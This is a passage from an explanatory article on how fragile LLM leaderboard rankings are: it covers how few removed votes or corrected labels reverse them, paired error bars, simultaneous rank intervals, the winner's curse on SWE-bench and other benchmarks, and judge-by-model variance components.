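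If each correction takes a point from A and gives one to B, a lead of L questions disappears after L/2 corrections, and one more puts B ahead. Deleting a faulty question has half the effect, because A loses its point and B gains nothing. If B trailed by five questions, it would need six deletions to pull ahead.

The number of labels that must change is the same whether or not the lead was luck. A's lead of five might come from 30 questions that only A got right and 25 that only B got right. Its standard error is then about √55, or 7.4 questions, and another set of questions could easily have put B first. If the lead comes instead from five questions that only A got right and none that only B got right, the standard error is about √5, or 2.2, and luck is a much less likely explanation. In both cases, three corrections reverse the order if all three go against A, but real corrections, like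 those to BIRD, go in both directions.

### Finding the votes that matter most

Votes are harder to analyze than answer keys, because in a Bradley–Terry fit a vote between A and some third model also affects the gap between A and B. Trying every combination of votes is infeasible. One public Chatbot Arena dataset has 57,477 votes, which make 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Testing the removal of each pair would take 52 years at one second per refit.

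In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues used a shortcut from economics, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) describe in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. Each vote gets a weight, 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't. Calculus gives the rate at which A's lead over B changes as one vote's weight starts to fall from 1. Assuming that the rate stays constant all the way down to 0 gives an estimate of what removing the vote would do, with no refitting. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the estimate is

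change in A's lead ≈ (p − y) × c

Here y is 1 if the first model in the comparison won and 0 if it lost, p is its fitted chance of winning, and c is how strongly a result between those two models affects A's lead. Suppose A had a 95 per cent chance of beating a weak model. Removing a vote in which A lost to that model raises A's lead by 0.95c, which is 19 times the 0.05c by which removing a win lowers it.

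The full search has four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose two models.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to support the current order, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and see whether the order has changed.

The same search can test whether the top five models change. The top five changes only if a model outside it overtakes one inside it, so with 64 models there are 5 × 59 = 295 pairs to check. Huang and colleagues start with the closest pair and stop at the first change. On about 50,000 votes, checking both the leader and the top five took under three minutes on a personal computer.

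Because of the refit in the last step, every change they report is certain, but they may miss others. Several votes can have a large effect together even though none stands out alone, which statisticians call masking. The published counts are therefore upper limits, and a smaller set of votes might have the same effect.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search on most of the same datasets. They removed 179 votes to change the leader on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, while Huang and colleagues had needed only 18. The upper limit found by a search can therefore be far above the smallest number of votes needed, and failing to find a small set that changes the leader is weak evidence that none exists.

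### From two votes to 92

Huang and colleagues searched nine datasets, including two from sport for comparison.

| Dataset | Who or what decided | Comparisons | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
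| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Rankings based on human votes were not consistently easier or harder to change than rankings based on a judge model's verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took the removal of 2 human votes or 9 judge-model verdicts, while changing the top three took 29 human votes or 24 judge-model verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judge model's ranking was easier to change. These counts depend heavily on how close the leading models were, so they are weak evidence of whose verdicts are better.

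Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and tennis rankings, which involve neither questions nor annotators, are nearly as robust.

### Why two votes were enough

Both votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by a preview version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B. In one case, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the weaker model's list of AI projects, most of which had little to do with C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's.

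The simpler explanation for why two votes could decide the ranking is that another GPT-4 preview was almost exactly level with this one. The formula picks out surprising losses by design and doesn't use the text of the answers, so its selection of these two votes doesn't show that they were bad. Other losses to equally weak models would have had much the same effect.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, 100 times, and the leader changed in 23 trials. This result lets us estimate how close the top two models were. Removing a random share f of the votes typically shifts a lead by about √f standard errors, which is 0.1 standard errors here. For the leader to change that often, the original lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. (Removing 0.1 per cent changed the leader in three of 100 trials, which gives about 0.06.) A fresh sample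 of votes would have put the other model first almost half the time. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials that removed 1 per cent of the votes.

A leader with a wider gap over the next model is harder to displace. When Huang and colleagues left out the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and when they left out the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63. They still call this remarkably sensitive, since 63 is only 0.1 per cent of all the votes. That percentage exaggerates the fragility, because every vote they removed involved at least one of the two models that changed order, and most votes in the dataset involve neither. The average model on Chatbot Arena took part in about 1,800 comparisons, and 63 is 3.5 per cent of those.

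*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) kept models' predictions fixed and changed how they were scored. The order of two models reversed in 13 of 57 checks, and most of these reversals were also between models that were statistically tied.

Changing a few votes leaves most of a leaderboard in the same order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues switched 30 Chatbot Arena votes from one model to the other, choosing the votes to disturb the ranking as much as possible. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was still about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Switching 30 random votes hardly changed the ranking.

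### What does the count add to a confidence interval?

If the lead on Chatbot Arena was a small fraction of a standard error, an ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the order was uncertain. The number of votes that must change is more informative when the lead is statistically secure. A simple case is two models that visitors compare only with each other.

| Votes for A and for B | A's lead in standard errors | Votes that must switch to B | Share of all votes |
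|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 and 4,900 | 2 | 101 | 1% |
| 510,000 and 490,000 | 20 | 10,001 | 1% |
| 501,000 and 499,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

A wins 51 per cent of the votes in the first two rows. Collecting a hundred times as many votes makes luck a far less plausible explanation for the lead, but switching 1 per cent of them would still erase it. Broderick and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of sensitivity doesn't vanish as the data grow, even when the statistical model is exactly right.

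The share of votes therefore measures how much one-sided error it would take to change a ranking, whereas a confidence interval covers only random variation in which votes came in. Standard intervals also treat votes as independent draws from one population, but the same person may cast several votes on Arena. If a leaderboard's operators suspect that 1 per cent of the votes are fake and all favour one model, even a lead of 20 standard errors may not be enough to show that the model is better.

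The last row of the table shows why small datasets can look robust. For a lead of two standard errors, the share of votes that must switch is 1 per cent with 10,000 votes and 0.1 per cent with a million. The share for the tennis ranking could hardly have been very small, because one match out of 278 is already 0.36 per cent.

A fixed cut-off has a similar problem. In their conference slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1 per cent of the data changes it. In a contest between two models, every lead smaller than 50.5 to 49.5, or about 3.5 points on Arena's scale, would fail, however many votes were cast. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them.

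Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that take uncertainty into account. Arena publishes one in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena (0.05 per cent) let another model join the group in first place. The same change required removing 125 votes from Vision Arena (0.4 per cent) and 25 from Search Arena (0.1 per cent). Huang and colleagues conclude that the rankings' sensitivity to removing a few votes isn't caused by ignoring statistical uncertainty.

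This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can join the group as soon as two barely separated intervals touch.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model's interval must end up entirely above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order. At one boundary in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking, for example, reversing the order took 2 removals and meeting the harder test took 19.

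Medical researchers have long debated a similar count, the fragility index of a clinical trial. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to differ for the result to gain or lose statistical significance. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* found a median index of three across 66 trials with premature babies. The index had a correlation of −0.86 with the p-value, so it added little information beyond the p-value. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* adds that even well-powered trials can have a low index, partly because planners try not to recruit more patients than they need.

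The index can also depend on unusual patients. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, describe a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated ones had a medical event. Changing seven outcomes would make the difference significant, but all seven must come from the 15 untreated patients who had the event, who make up 1.9 per cent of the trial. Alexander and colleagues suggest asking how large a group must be before more than half of all groups of that size could change the result.

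The same idea applies to the answer key. If only A got 30 of the questions right, correcting the key on three of them can put B first. But a random set of questions would need to include 44 to have a better than even chance of containing three of those 30.

### Careless votes and planted votes

Careless voters, whom Zhao and colleagues call apathetic, don't target the votes that would do the most damage. In the random-vote experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues also tried shares below 10 per cent, and the results suggest that much of the movement in their three test models' ranks was chance. A steady effect would have pushed Llama 2 13B in one direction, but it started in 39th place, stayed there with 1 per cent random votes, fell to 41st with 5 per cent, and rose to 34th with 10 per cent.

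Votes that all favour one model shift the ranking more. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a developer who cast 10 per cent of votes for its own model, all three test models rose by at least four places. They also showed that such an attack was feasible at the time. Their software recognised at least 91 per cent of a target model's answers, and in October 2024 their program got past the live site's bot checks and voted, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the data. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. It is sensible to calculate the worst case when someone may be trying to cause it.

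### Reporting how many labels would have to change

A study can report, next to its results, how many labels would have to change to reverse them. Crayton (2026, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then sent follow-up prompts. A judge model labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. Crayton compares prompts rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. Each comparison uses 600 labels, 300 per prompt.

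| Comparison | Difference in unsupported claims (points) | Label changes that would erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty, against a neutral request to reconsider | +2.3 | 7 (1.2%) |
| Insisting that the thing exists, against the neutral request | +7.0 | 21 (3.5%) |
| Insisting that the thing exists, against telling the model to assume so and answer directly | −16.7 | 50 (8.3%) |

Each count is the difference multiplied by 300, so for a reader who knows the sample size it is useful only alongside a measured error rate. A second judge model disagreed with the first on 4.75 per cent of labels, or about 28 in 600, which is more than enough to erase the first two differences if every disagreement shifted them in the same direction. But the disagreements partly cancelled out, and the second judge's labels gave differences of +2.3, +10.7 and −19.0, with the same signs as the first judge's.

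Labelling errors don't always cancel out when two models are compared. Crayton's original automatic scorer had put the first difference at 9.3 points, which would have taken 28 label changes to erase. Using the judge model's labels reduced it to 2.3 points, equivalent to 21 of those changes, because the scorer's errors had favoured one side of the comparison. To know whether the number of label changes needed is large enough to trust the ranking of two models, a benchmark's developers would need to relabel a sample of both models' answers to the same questions and measure how far the errors favour one model.

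## How can the uncertainty of a rank be measured?

Suppose two models, A and B, attempt the same 500 coding tasks. Both solve 345, both fail 95, A alone solves 32, and B alone solves 28. A scores 75.4 per cent and B 74.6, so A ranks first by 0.8 points. Even if every label is right, B might have ranked first on another 500 tasks of the same kind.

### Two models on the same tasks

Only the 60 tasks on which the models differ say anything about their order. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss between them, and 60 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 32 to 28 about 70 per cent of the time. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the usual paired comparison for right-or-wrong answers. The standard error of the gap, as *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives it, is

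√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one model solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it comes to about 1.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval for A's lead runs from −2.2 to +3.8 points.

Developers often publish a separate standard error for each model, which would be about 1.9 points here. Someone who combined the two as if the models had answered different questions would get √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7 points, nearly twice the paired figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula that explains the difference:

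SE²(gap) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

The last term contains r, the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, which is 0.68 in this example. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores but changes the gap between them little. The correct, paired error for the gap is therefore smaller than the unpaired one, by an amount that depends on the models. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness* compares models before and after extra training, and its paired errors were between 18 and 91 per cent of the unpaired ones.

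Ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. If the 60 tasks had split 40 to 20, A would have scored 77 per cent and B 73, and the paired interval for A's lead would run from 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero. The separate intervals, 73.3 to 80.7 for A and 69.1 to 76.9 for B, would still overlap a lot, and a reader who took overlap to mean a tie would miss the difference. With scores like these, separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 7.6 points, while the paired interval excludes zero once the gap is little more than 3.

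*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model can't, in general, show the uncertainty of every comparison on a leaderboard, however the bars' lengths are chosen. Suppose models A and B are near copies of each other, and so are C and D, but A and C have little in common. The score gaps between A and B and between C and D then have small errors, but the gap between A and C has a large one. Bars short enough for the first two comparisons are too short for the third.

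### What counts as one observation?

The formula for the paired error assumes that tasks are independent, but on many benchmarks they aren't. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in one language will often fail it in another. When Miller treated each group of translations as a unit, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error tripled.

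How certain a ranking looks can depend on what is counted as one observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used results from 15 models on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they counted each answer as an observation, even closely scored models in the middle of the list had only one possible rank. When they counted each subject as an observation, the average scores stayed the same, but the rank intervals widened and overlapped, so that three different models could be fourth.

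The first analysis estimates which model does better on these particular questions, and the second estimates which would do better on new subjects. Someone choosing a model for work that MMLU doesn't cover needs the second. Using prompt wordings as the unit gave narrow intervals again, so on this benchmark the ranking depends more on the choice of subjects than on the wording of the prompt.

A narrow interval can also make a trivial difference look important. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as two percentage points, and ranking one model above another only if the data show that the gap between them is larger than the margin.

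### From pairs to a whole leaderboard

A test with a 5 per cent error rate is reasonable for one pair of models, but a leaderboard contains many pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which form six pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. In the paper's simulation, where the tests share data, it was about 19 per cent. A leaderboard of 173 equally good models has 14,878 pairs, and testing each at 5 per cent would produce about 744 false differences on average. When *evalci* (2026), a software library, reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

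Economists have worked out how to turn corrected comparisons into ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, use this procedure:

1. Estimate the gap between every pair and its standard error.
2. Find a multiplier k large enough that, with 95 per cent probability, all the intervals "gap ± k standard errors" contain the true gaps at once.
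3. For each item in the ranking, count how many others are clearly above it and how many are clearly below it.
4. Its rank interval then runs from 1 + (number clearly above) to (total number of items) − (number clearly below).

A rank interval can miss the true rank only if at least one of the gap intervals misses the true gap, so the rank intervals simultaneously contain all the true ranks at least 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this simultaneous coverage.

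The multiplier k rises from 1.96 for one pair to about 3.16 for all pairs among ten models with equal and independent errors. On a leaderboard of ten such models, the 40-to-20 split would give a lead of 4.0 points plus or minus 4.9, so the order would be unsettled again.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five American areas, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life.

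| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, so Trenton can be second, third or fourth. Jordan's large standard error widens its own rank interval and those of its neighbours, because it is unclear whether they are above or below Jordan.

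The right set of comparisons depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer interested in one model needs only the comparisons that involve it, which allows a smaller multiplier and sometimes a narrower interval. A claim about the whole list requires every comparison. Someone drawing up a shortlist can ask which items could be among the best two. In the example above, four of the five areas could be, all except Albany. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) is free software that handles all three cases.

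Some real rankings pass this test. Conclusions about which countries do best and worst on the PISA school tests were fairly robust, and so was the order of the 50 most populous American areas. But when the list included all American areas, Mogstad and colleagues could rarely say whether a given place ranked high or low. Longer lists tend to have more items close together, and the same can happen as a leaderboard adds models.

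Leaderboards raise two further problems. First, their data may be votes instead of test scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) constructs simultaneous rank intervals for Bradley–Terry scores by the same kind of counting. Second, people check leaderboards repeatedly and may announce a winner as soon as one appears, which makes it more likely that the winner is ahead only by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rank intervals that keep their error rate however often people check.

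### How Arena turns intervals into ranks

Arena uses a simpler rule, based on a separate interval for each model's score. Next to the raw rank, which is just the model's position by score, it publishes a "rank spread":

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

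On the November 2026 text board described in the first section, the leader's interval was 1,516 to 1,536 and the runner-up's was 1,517 to 1,527. The intervals overlap, so the runner-up's best possible rank was first.

Separating two models only when their 95 per cent intervals do not overlap is stricter than necessary for any one pair. If the two scores have equal and independent errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is 2.8 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. The rule would then wrongly separate two equally good models only about once in 180 comparisons.

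The rule can be too lenient for a whole leaderboard because it doesn't adjust for the number of models. Under the same assumptions, the chance of wrongly separating at least one pair is just under 5 per cent among five equally good models, but about 15 per cent among ten. Mogstad and colleagues examined a method that avoids this by making each model's interval wide enough that all the intervals contain the true scores at once with the stated confidence. In their simulations, the resulting rank intervals were generally much wider than those built from the gaps between scores.

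Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can contradict its own score intervals. If three models have score intervals of 10 to 14, 7 to 11 and 4 to 8, the first model's rank spread is 1 to 2 and the third's is 2 to 3. These spreads overlap at 2, although the first model's score interval lies entirely above the third's. Comparing the two models' score intervals directly is safer, and calculating an interval for the difference between their scores is safer still.

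### The winner's curse

The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because a model usually comes first partly by being good and partly by being lucky with the tasks. Economists call this the winner's curse, after bidders who won auctions for oil leases by overestimating what the oil was worth.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate two models that truly solve 50.0 and 50.5 per cent of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the worse model won 43 per cent of the time. The winner's score averaged 51.5 per cent, while its true ability averaged 50.3 per cent, an overstatement known as the winner's curse. When the true abilities were 50 and 60 per cent, the better model nearly always won and the winner's curse almost vanished, so the curse is strongest when the order is least certain.

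To measure both problems, Xu and colleagues start from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. They then take these steps:

1. Draw some of the rows at random, with replacement, so that a task can appear more than once. The number drawn is N^0.9, where N is the number of tasks, which means 268 draws from 500. Each row keeps all the models' results on that task together.
2. Rank the models on these rows alone.
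3. Repeat this 5,000 times and record how often each model takes each place. The resulting table is the rank probability matrix.
4. For each model, cut off the best and worst 10 per cent of its places. What remains is its 80 per cent rank interval.
5. Go down the leaderboard and put models in the same tier as long as their rank intervals all have at least one place in common. When a model's interval breaks the pattern, start a new tier.

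The same resamples can be used to correct the leading score. In each one, Xu and colleagues take the top-scoring model and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the resampled tasks. The average difference measures how much winning inflates a score in a resample. The full benchmark has more tasks and therefore less noise, so they scale the difference to it by multiplying by √(m/N), where m is the number of tasks drawn and N is the number in the full benchmark.

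### Why not resample all the tasks?

The ordinary bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty, would draw 500 tasks with replacement from the original 500. It works well for averages but fails for ranks when models are equally good. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A happens to lead by 1.5 standard errors. The leads in the resamples vary around this lead instead of around zero, so A comes first in about 93 per cent of them, although it has only an even chance of beating B on new tasks. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the chance lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

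With more than two tied items, Mogstad and colleagues show, rank intervals from the ordinary bootstrap miss the true rank too often, and the chance that they contain it falls towards zero as the number of tied items grows. (Their own method can still use the bootstrap to find the multiplier k, because it resamples the errors in the gaps instead of the ranks.)

Drawing fewer tasks makes each resample noisier, so the lucky lead has less effect on which model comes first. In the example, A would come first in about 86 per cent of resamples of 268 tasks and 67 per cent of resamples of 41. The proof that the method works requires the resample's share of the benchmark to shrink towards zero as the benchmark grows. Drawing 268 of the 500 tasks reduces the effect of the lucky lead but doesn't remove it.

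Very small resamples, by contrast, make real differences harder to detect. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, the better model came first in 97 per cent of resamples of 268 tasks, but in only 81 per cent of resamples of 41. Xu and colleagues chose the exponent 0.9 before looking at the leaderboards, and their simulations suggest it is a reasonable compromise unless many models are exactly tied.

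### Thirteen models in the top tier

Xu and colleagues applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, each a model together with the agent software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2 per cent. They ranked first in 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the resamples, and the third-placed entry ranked first in 26.4 per cent. Both leaders had a rank interval of 1 to 6, and 13 entries shared the leading tier. The correction lowered the leaders' score by 0.9 points, to 78.3.

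During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This is a good reason to distrust records set by small margins, but it doesn't show whether any particular record is a real improvement. The right test for that is a paired comparison with the previous leader, which could confirm a 0.8-point lead if the two entries had different results on very few tasks.

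In 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, several models shared the top tier. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leading score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
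| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |

Small benchmarks tend to need the largest corrections, but the gap between the top models also matters. Telecom has only 114 tasks, yet its leader came first in 94 per cent of resamples. Even where the top rank was uncertain, the data could separate many of the models that were further apart. SWE-bench Verified had 15 tiers and AlpacaEval 2 had 21.

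The leading tier of 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified depends on several choices. It grows to 15 entries when 90 per cent of each model's places are kept instead of 80, and to 29 when 99 per cent are kept. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from the same software project vary together, the tier shrank to four, though this is a rough check because there are only 12 projects. The tiers also lack the simultaneous coverage that Mogstad and colleagues provide. The tiers describe how the ranks varied across resamples and are best read as a warning about close scores.

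The score correction is better tested. Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average overstatement of the leader's score had a typical size of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. But a single corrected score was still typically off by about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 without the correction, because the method removes little of the random noise. The correction can also lower the leader's score too much when the leader is far ahead.

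### How many tasks are enough?

If the leading models are roughly tied, the expected inflation of the top score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. To keep it below a target ε, a benchmark needs about

N ≥ (δ / ε)²

tasks, where δ is the current inflation multiplied by the square root of the current number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues use an inflation of 1.12 points, the correction for first place alone. (The 0.9 points above is an average over first and second place, because two entries were tied.) This gives δ = 1.12 × √500, or about 25.1.

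| Acceptable inflation of the top score (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 158 |
| 1 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 2,522 |
| 0.25 | 10,086 |
| 0.1 | 63,035 |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. The figures hold if the new tasks are like the old ones and the set of models stays the same.

The rule concerns the size of the top score, and determining which of two models is better can take more tasks. In the opening example, the models differed on 12 per cent of tasks. If their true gap is 0.8 points and they keep differing at that rate, it would take about 7,200 tasks for a measured gap of 0.8 points to be significant. Even then, the measured gap would fall below that level half the time by chance. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take about 14,700 tasks.

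An easier way to reduce noise is to have each model answer every question several times and average the results, because part of the error comes from chance in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to impossible, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score. Repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

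### A narrow interval can surround the wrong order

All these intervals treat the labels, the judge and the rubric as fixed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the published responses and judge scores as they stand, so their intervals exclude even the variation from running the same judge again. On WildBench, the two-model leading tier is based only on GPT-4o's scores, so it doesn't show whether another judge would put the same two models on top.

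Two rankings can each be precise and still disagree. In the imaginary example from the first section, Judge 1 put model A five points ahead of B, and Judge 3 put B three points ahead of A. If the standard error of every gap is half a point, the procedure of Mogstad and colleagues gives each model a single possible rank under either judge, but A ranks first under Judge 1 and second under Judge 3.

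Han and Kim's human voters and the judge GPT-6 Luna had opposite, statistically significant preferences in seven pairs of models. An interval calculated from either set of verdicts would therefore have excluded the order that the other set supported.

Changing the labels can also change a score much more than the winner's curse does. The stricter SWE-bench tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points, about 18 times the correction for the winner's curse. The agent fell to fifth, which is still within the interval of 1 to 6 that Xu and colleagues give the leaders in their own snapshot, but their method doesn't guarantee that a rank will stay within its interval when the labels change.

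What a score measures can change while its confidence interval narrows. When Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session in May 2026, it said the extra votes would tighten its confidence intervals and stabilise ranks faster. It also said the new sessions had longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so the tighter intervals apply to scores on a somewhat different mix of requests.

In September 2026 Arena redefined the "steerability" score on its board for AI agents. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model earned no credit for getting things right the first time. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. The old score's error bars could not have shown how the models would rank under the new definition, no matter how many sessions were included. To measure that, the same sessions must be scored under both definitions.

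## How can a ranking be tested and corrected for the choice of judge and rubric?

Researchers can measure how much a ranking depends on its judge or rubric by saving one set of outputs from each model and having every judge score every output under every rubric. Statisticians call this a crossed design. All the models face the same tasks, judges and rubrics, so none gains from easier tasks or more lenient scoring. Analysts can then separate disagreements that change the order of the models from those that raise or lower all their scores together.

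### Splitting the scores into components

Generalizability theory, which Gringras used on safety scores, comes from educational testing. With a single rubric, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + judge + item + model × judge + model × item + judge × item + residual

The variance of each term is a variance component. Four of them matter for a ranking:

- σ²m is how much the models differ, averaged over all judges and items.
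- σ²mj is the model-by-judge interaction.
- σ²mi is how much a model's strength relative to the others changes from item to item.
- σ²res is everything left over, including chance variation between runs of the same judge.

A judge's severity and an item's difficulty each add the same amount to every model's score, so both cancel when we subtract one model's score from another's. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, therefore leaves severity out of the error for relative decisions, such as a ranking, but includes it for absolute decisions, such as whether a score meets a pass mark.

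Severity can vary widely with the prompt and the judge model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94 per cent of the variance in a model's benchmark score to differences between judges. But this figure is calculated separately for each model, where a judge's overall severity can't be separated from its interaction with that model, so we can't use it to determine how much the ranking would change.

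For a ranking based on nj judges and ni items, the coefficient for relative decisions is

G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mj/nj + σ²mi/ni + σ²res/(ni·nj))

G runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores in two studies of the same design, each with new judges and new items.

An imaginary leaderboard scored from 0 to 100 has variance components of 16, 9, 900 and 1,600. The first two mean that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points and that a judge typically favours or disfavours a model by 3 points. The table also shows the share of model pairs that two such studies would rank in opposite orders, if all the terms are normally distributed, and the smallest gap between two models that would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

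| Judges | Items | G | Pairs in opposite orders | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.53 | 32% | 10.4 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.61 | 29% | 8.9 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.64 | 28% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.73 | 24% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 20% | 5.3 |

With one judge, G can't rise above 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, because adding items doesn't reduce the interaction. Three judges with 500 items give a higher G than one judge with 2,000, and they need fewer verdicts. With three judges, adding more items becomes useful again.

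To estimate the interaction, analysts average each judge's scores for each model and remove the model's and the judge's overall averages. The remainder still includes item noise, which can look like a judge's preference. In this example, with 500 items, the remainder would have a variance of about 12.2. Noise accounts for 1,600/500 = 3.2 of that, which leaves about 9 for the interaction.

The formula can handle multiple rubrics the same way it handles multiple judges. The denominator then includes σ²mr/nr for the model-by-rubric interaction, where nr is the number of rubrics, plus smaller terms for combinations. If a leaderboard uses ten judges but only one rubric, the denominator still includes all of σ²mr because nr is 1.

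The formula treats the judges as a sample from a larger group of equally acceptable judges. If readers care only about one particular judge's opinion, that judge's preferences become part of what the leaderboard measures, and the coefficient for one judge and 500 items becomes (16 + 9)/(16 + 9 + 1.8 + 3.2), or 0.83. The ranking would therefore repeat well with that judge but poorly with a different one.

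### How low is the ceiling in practice?

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these components from 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5, three times each, on questions from several benchmarks. Anand's main result uses only the six current judges, because the other three were a deliberately weak judge, an old model and a second copy of another judge.

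| Source of the questions | Highest G with one judge, all nine | Highest G with one judge, six current | Judges needed for G = 0.8, all nine | Judges needed for G = 0.8, six current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
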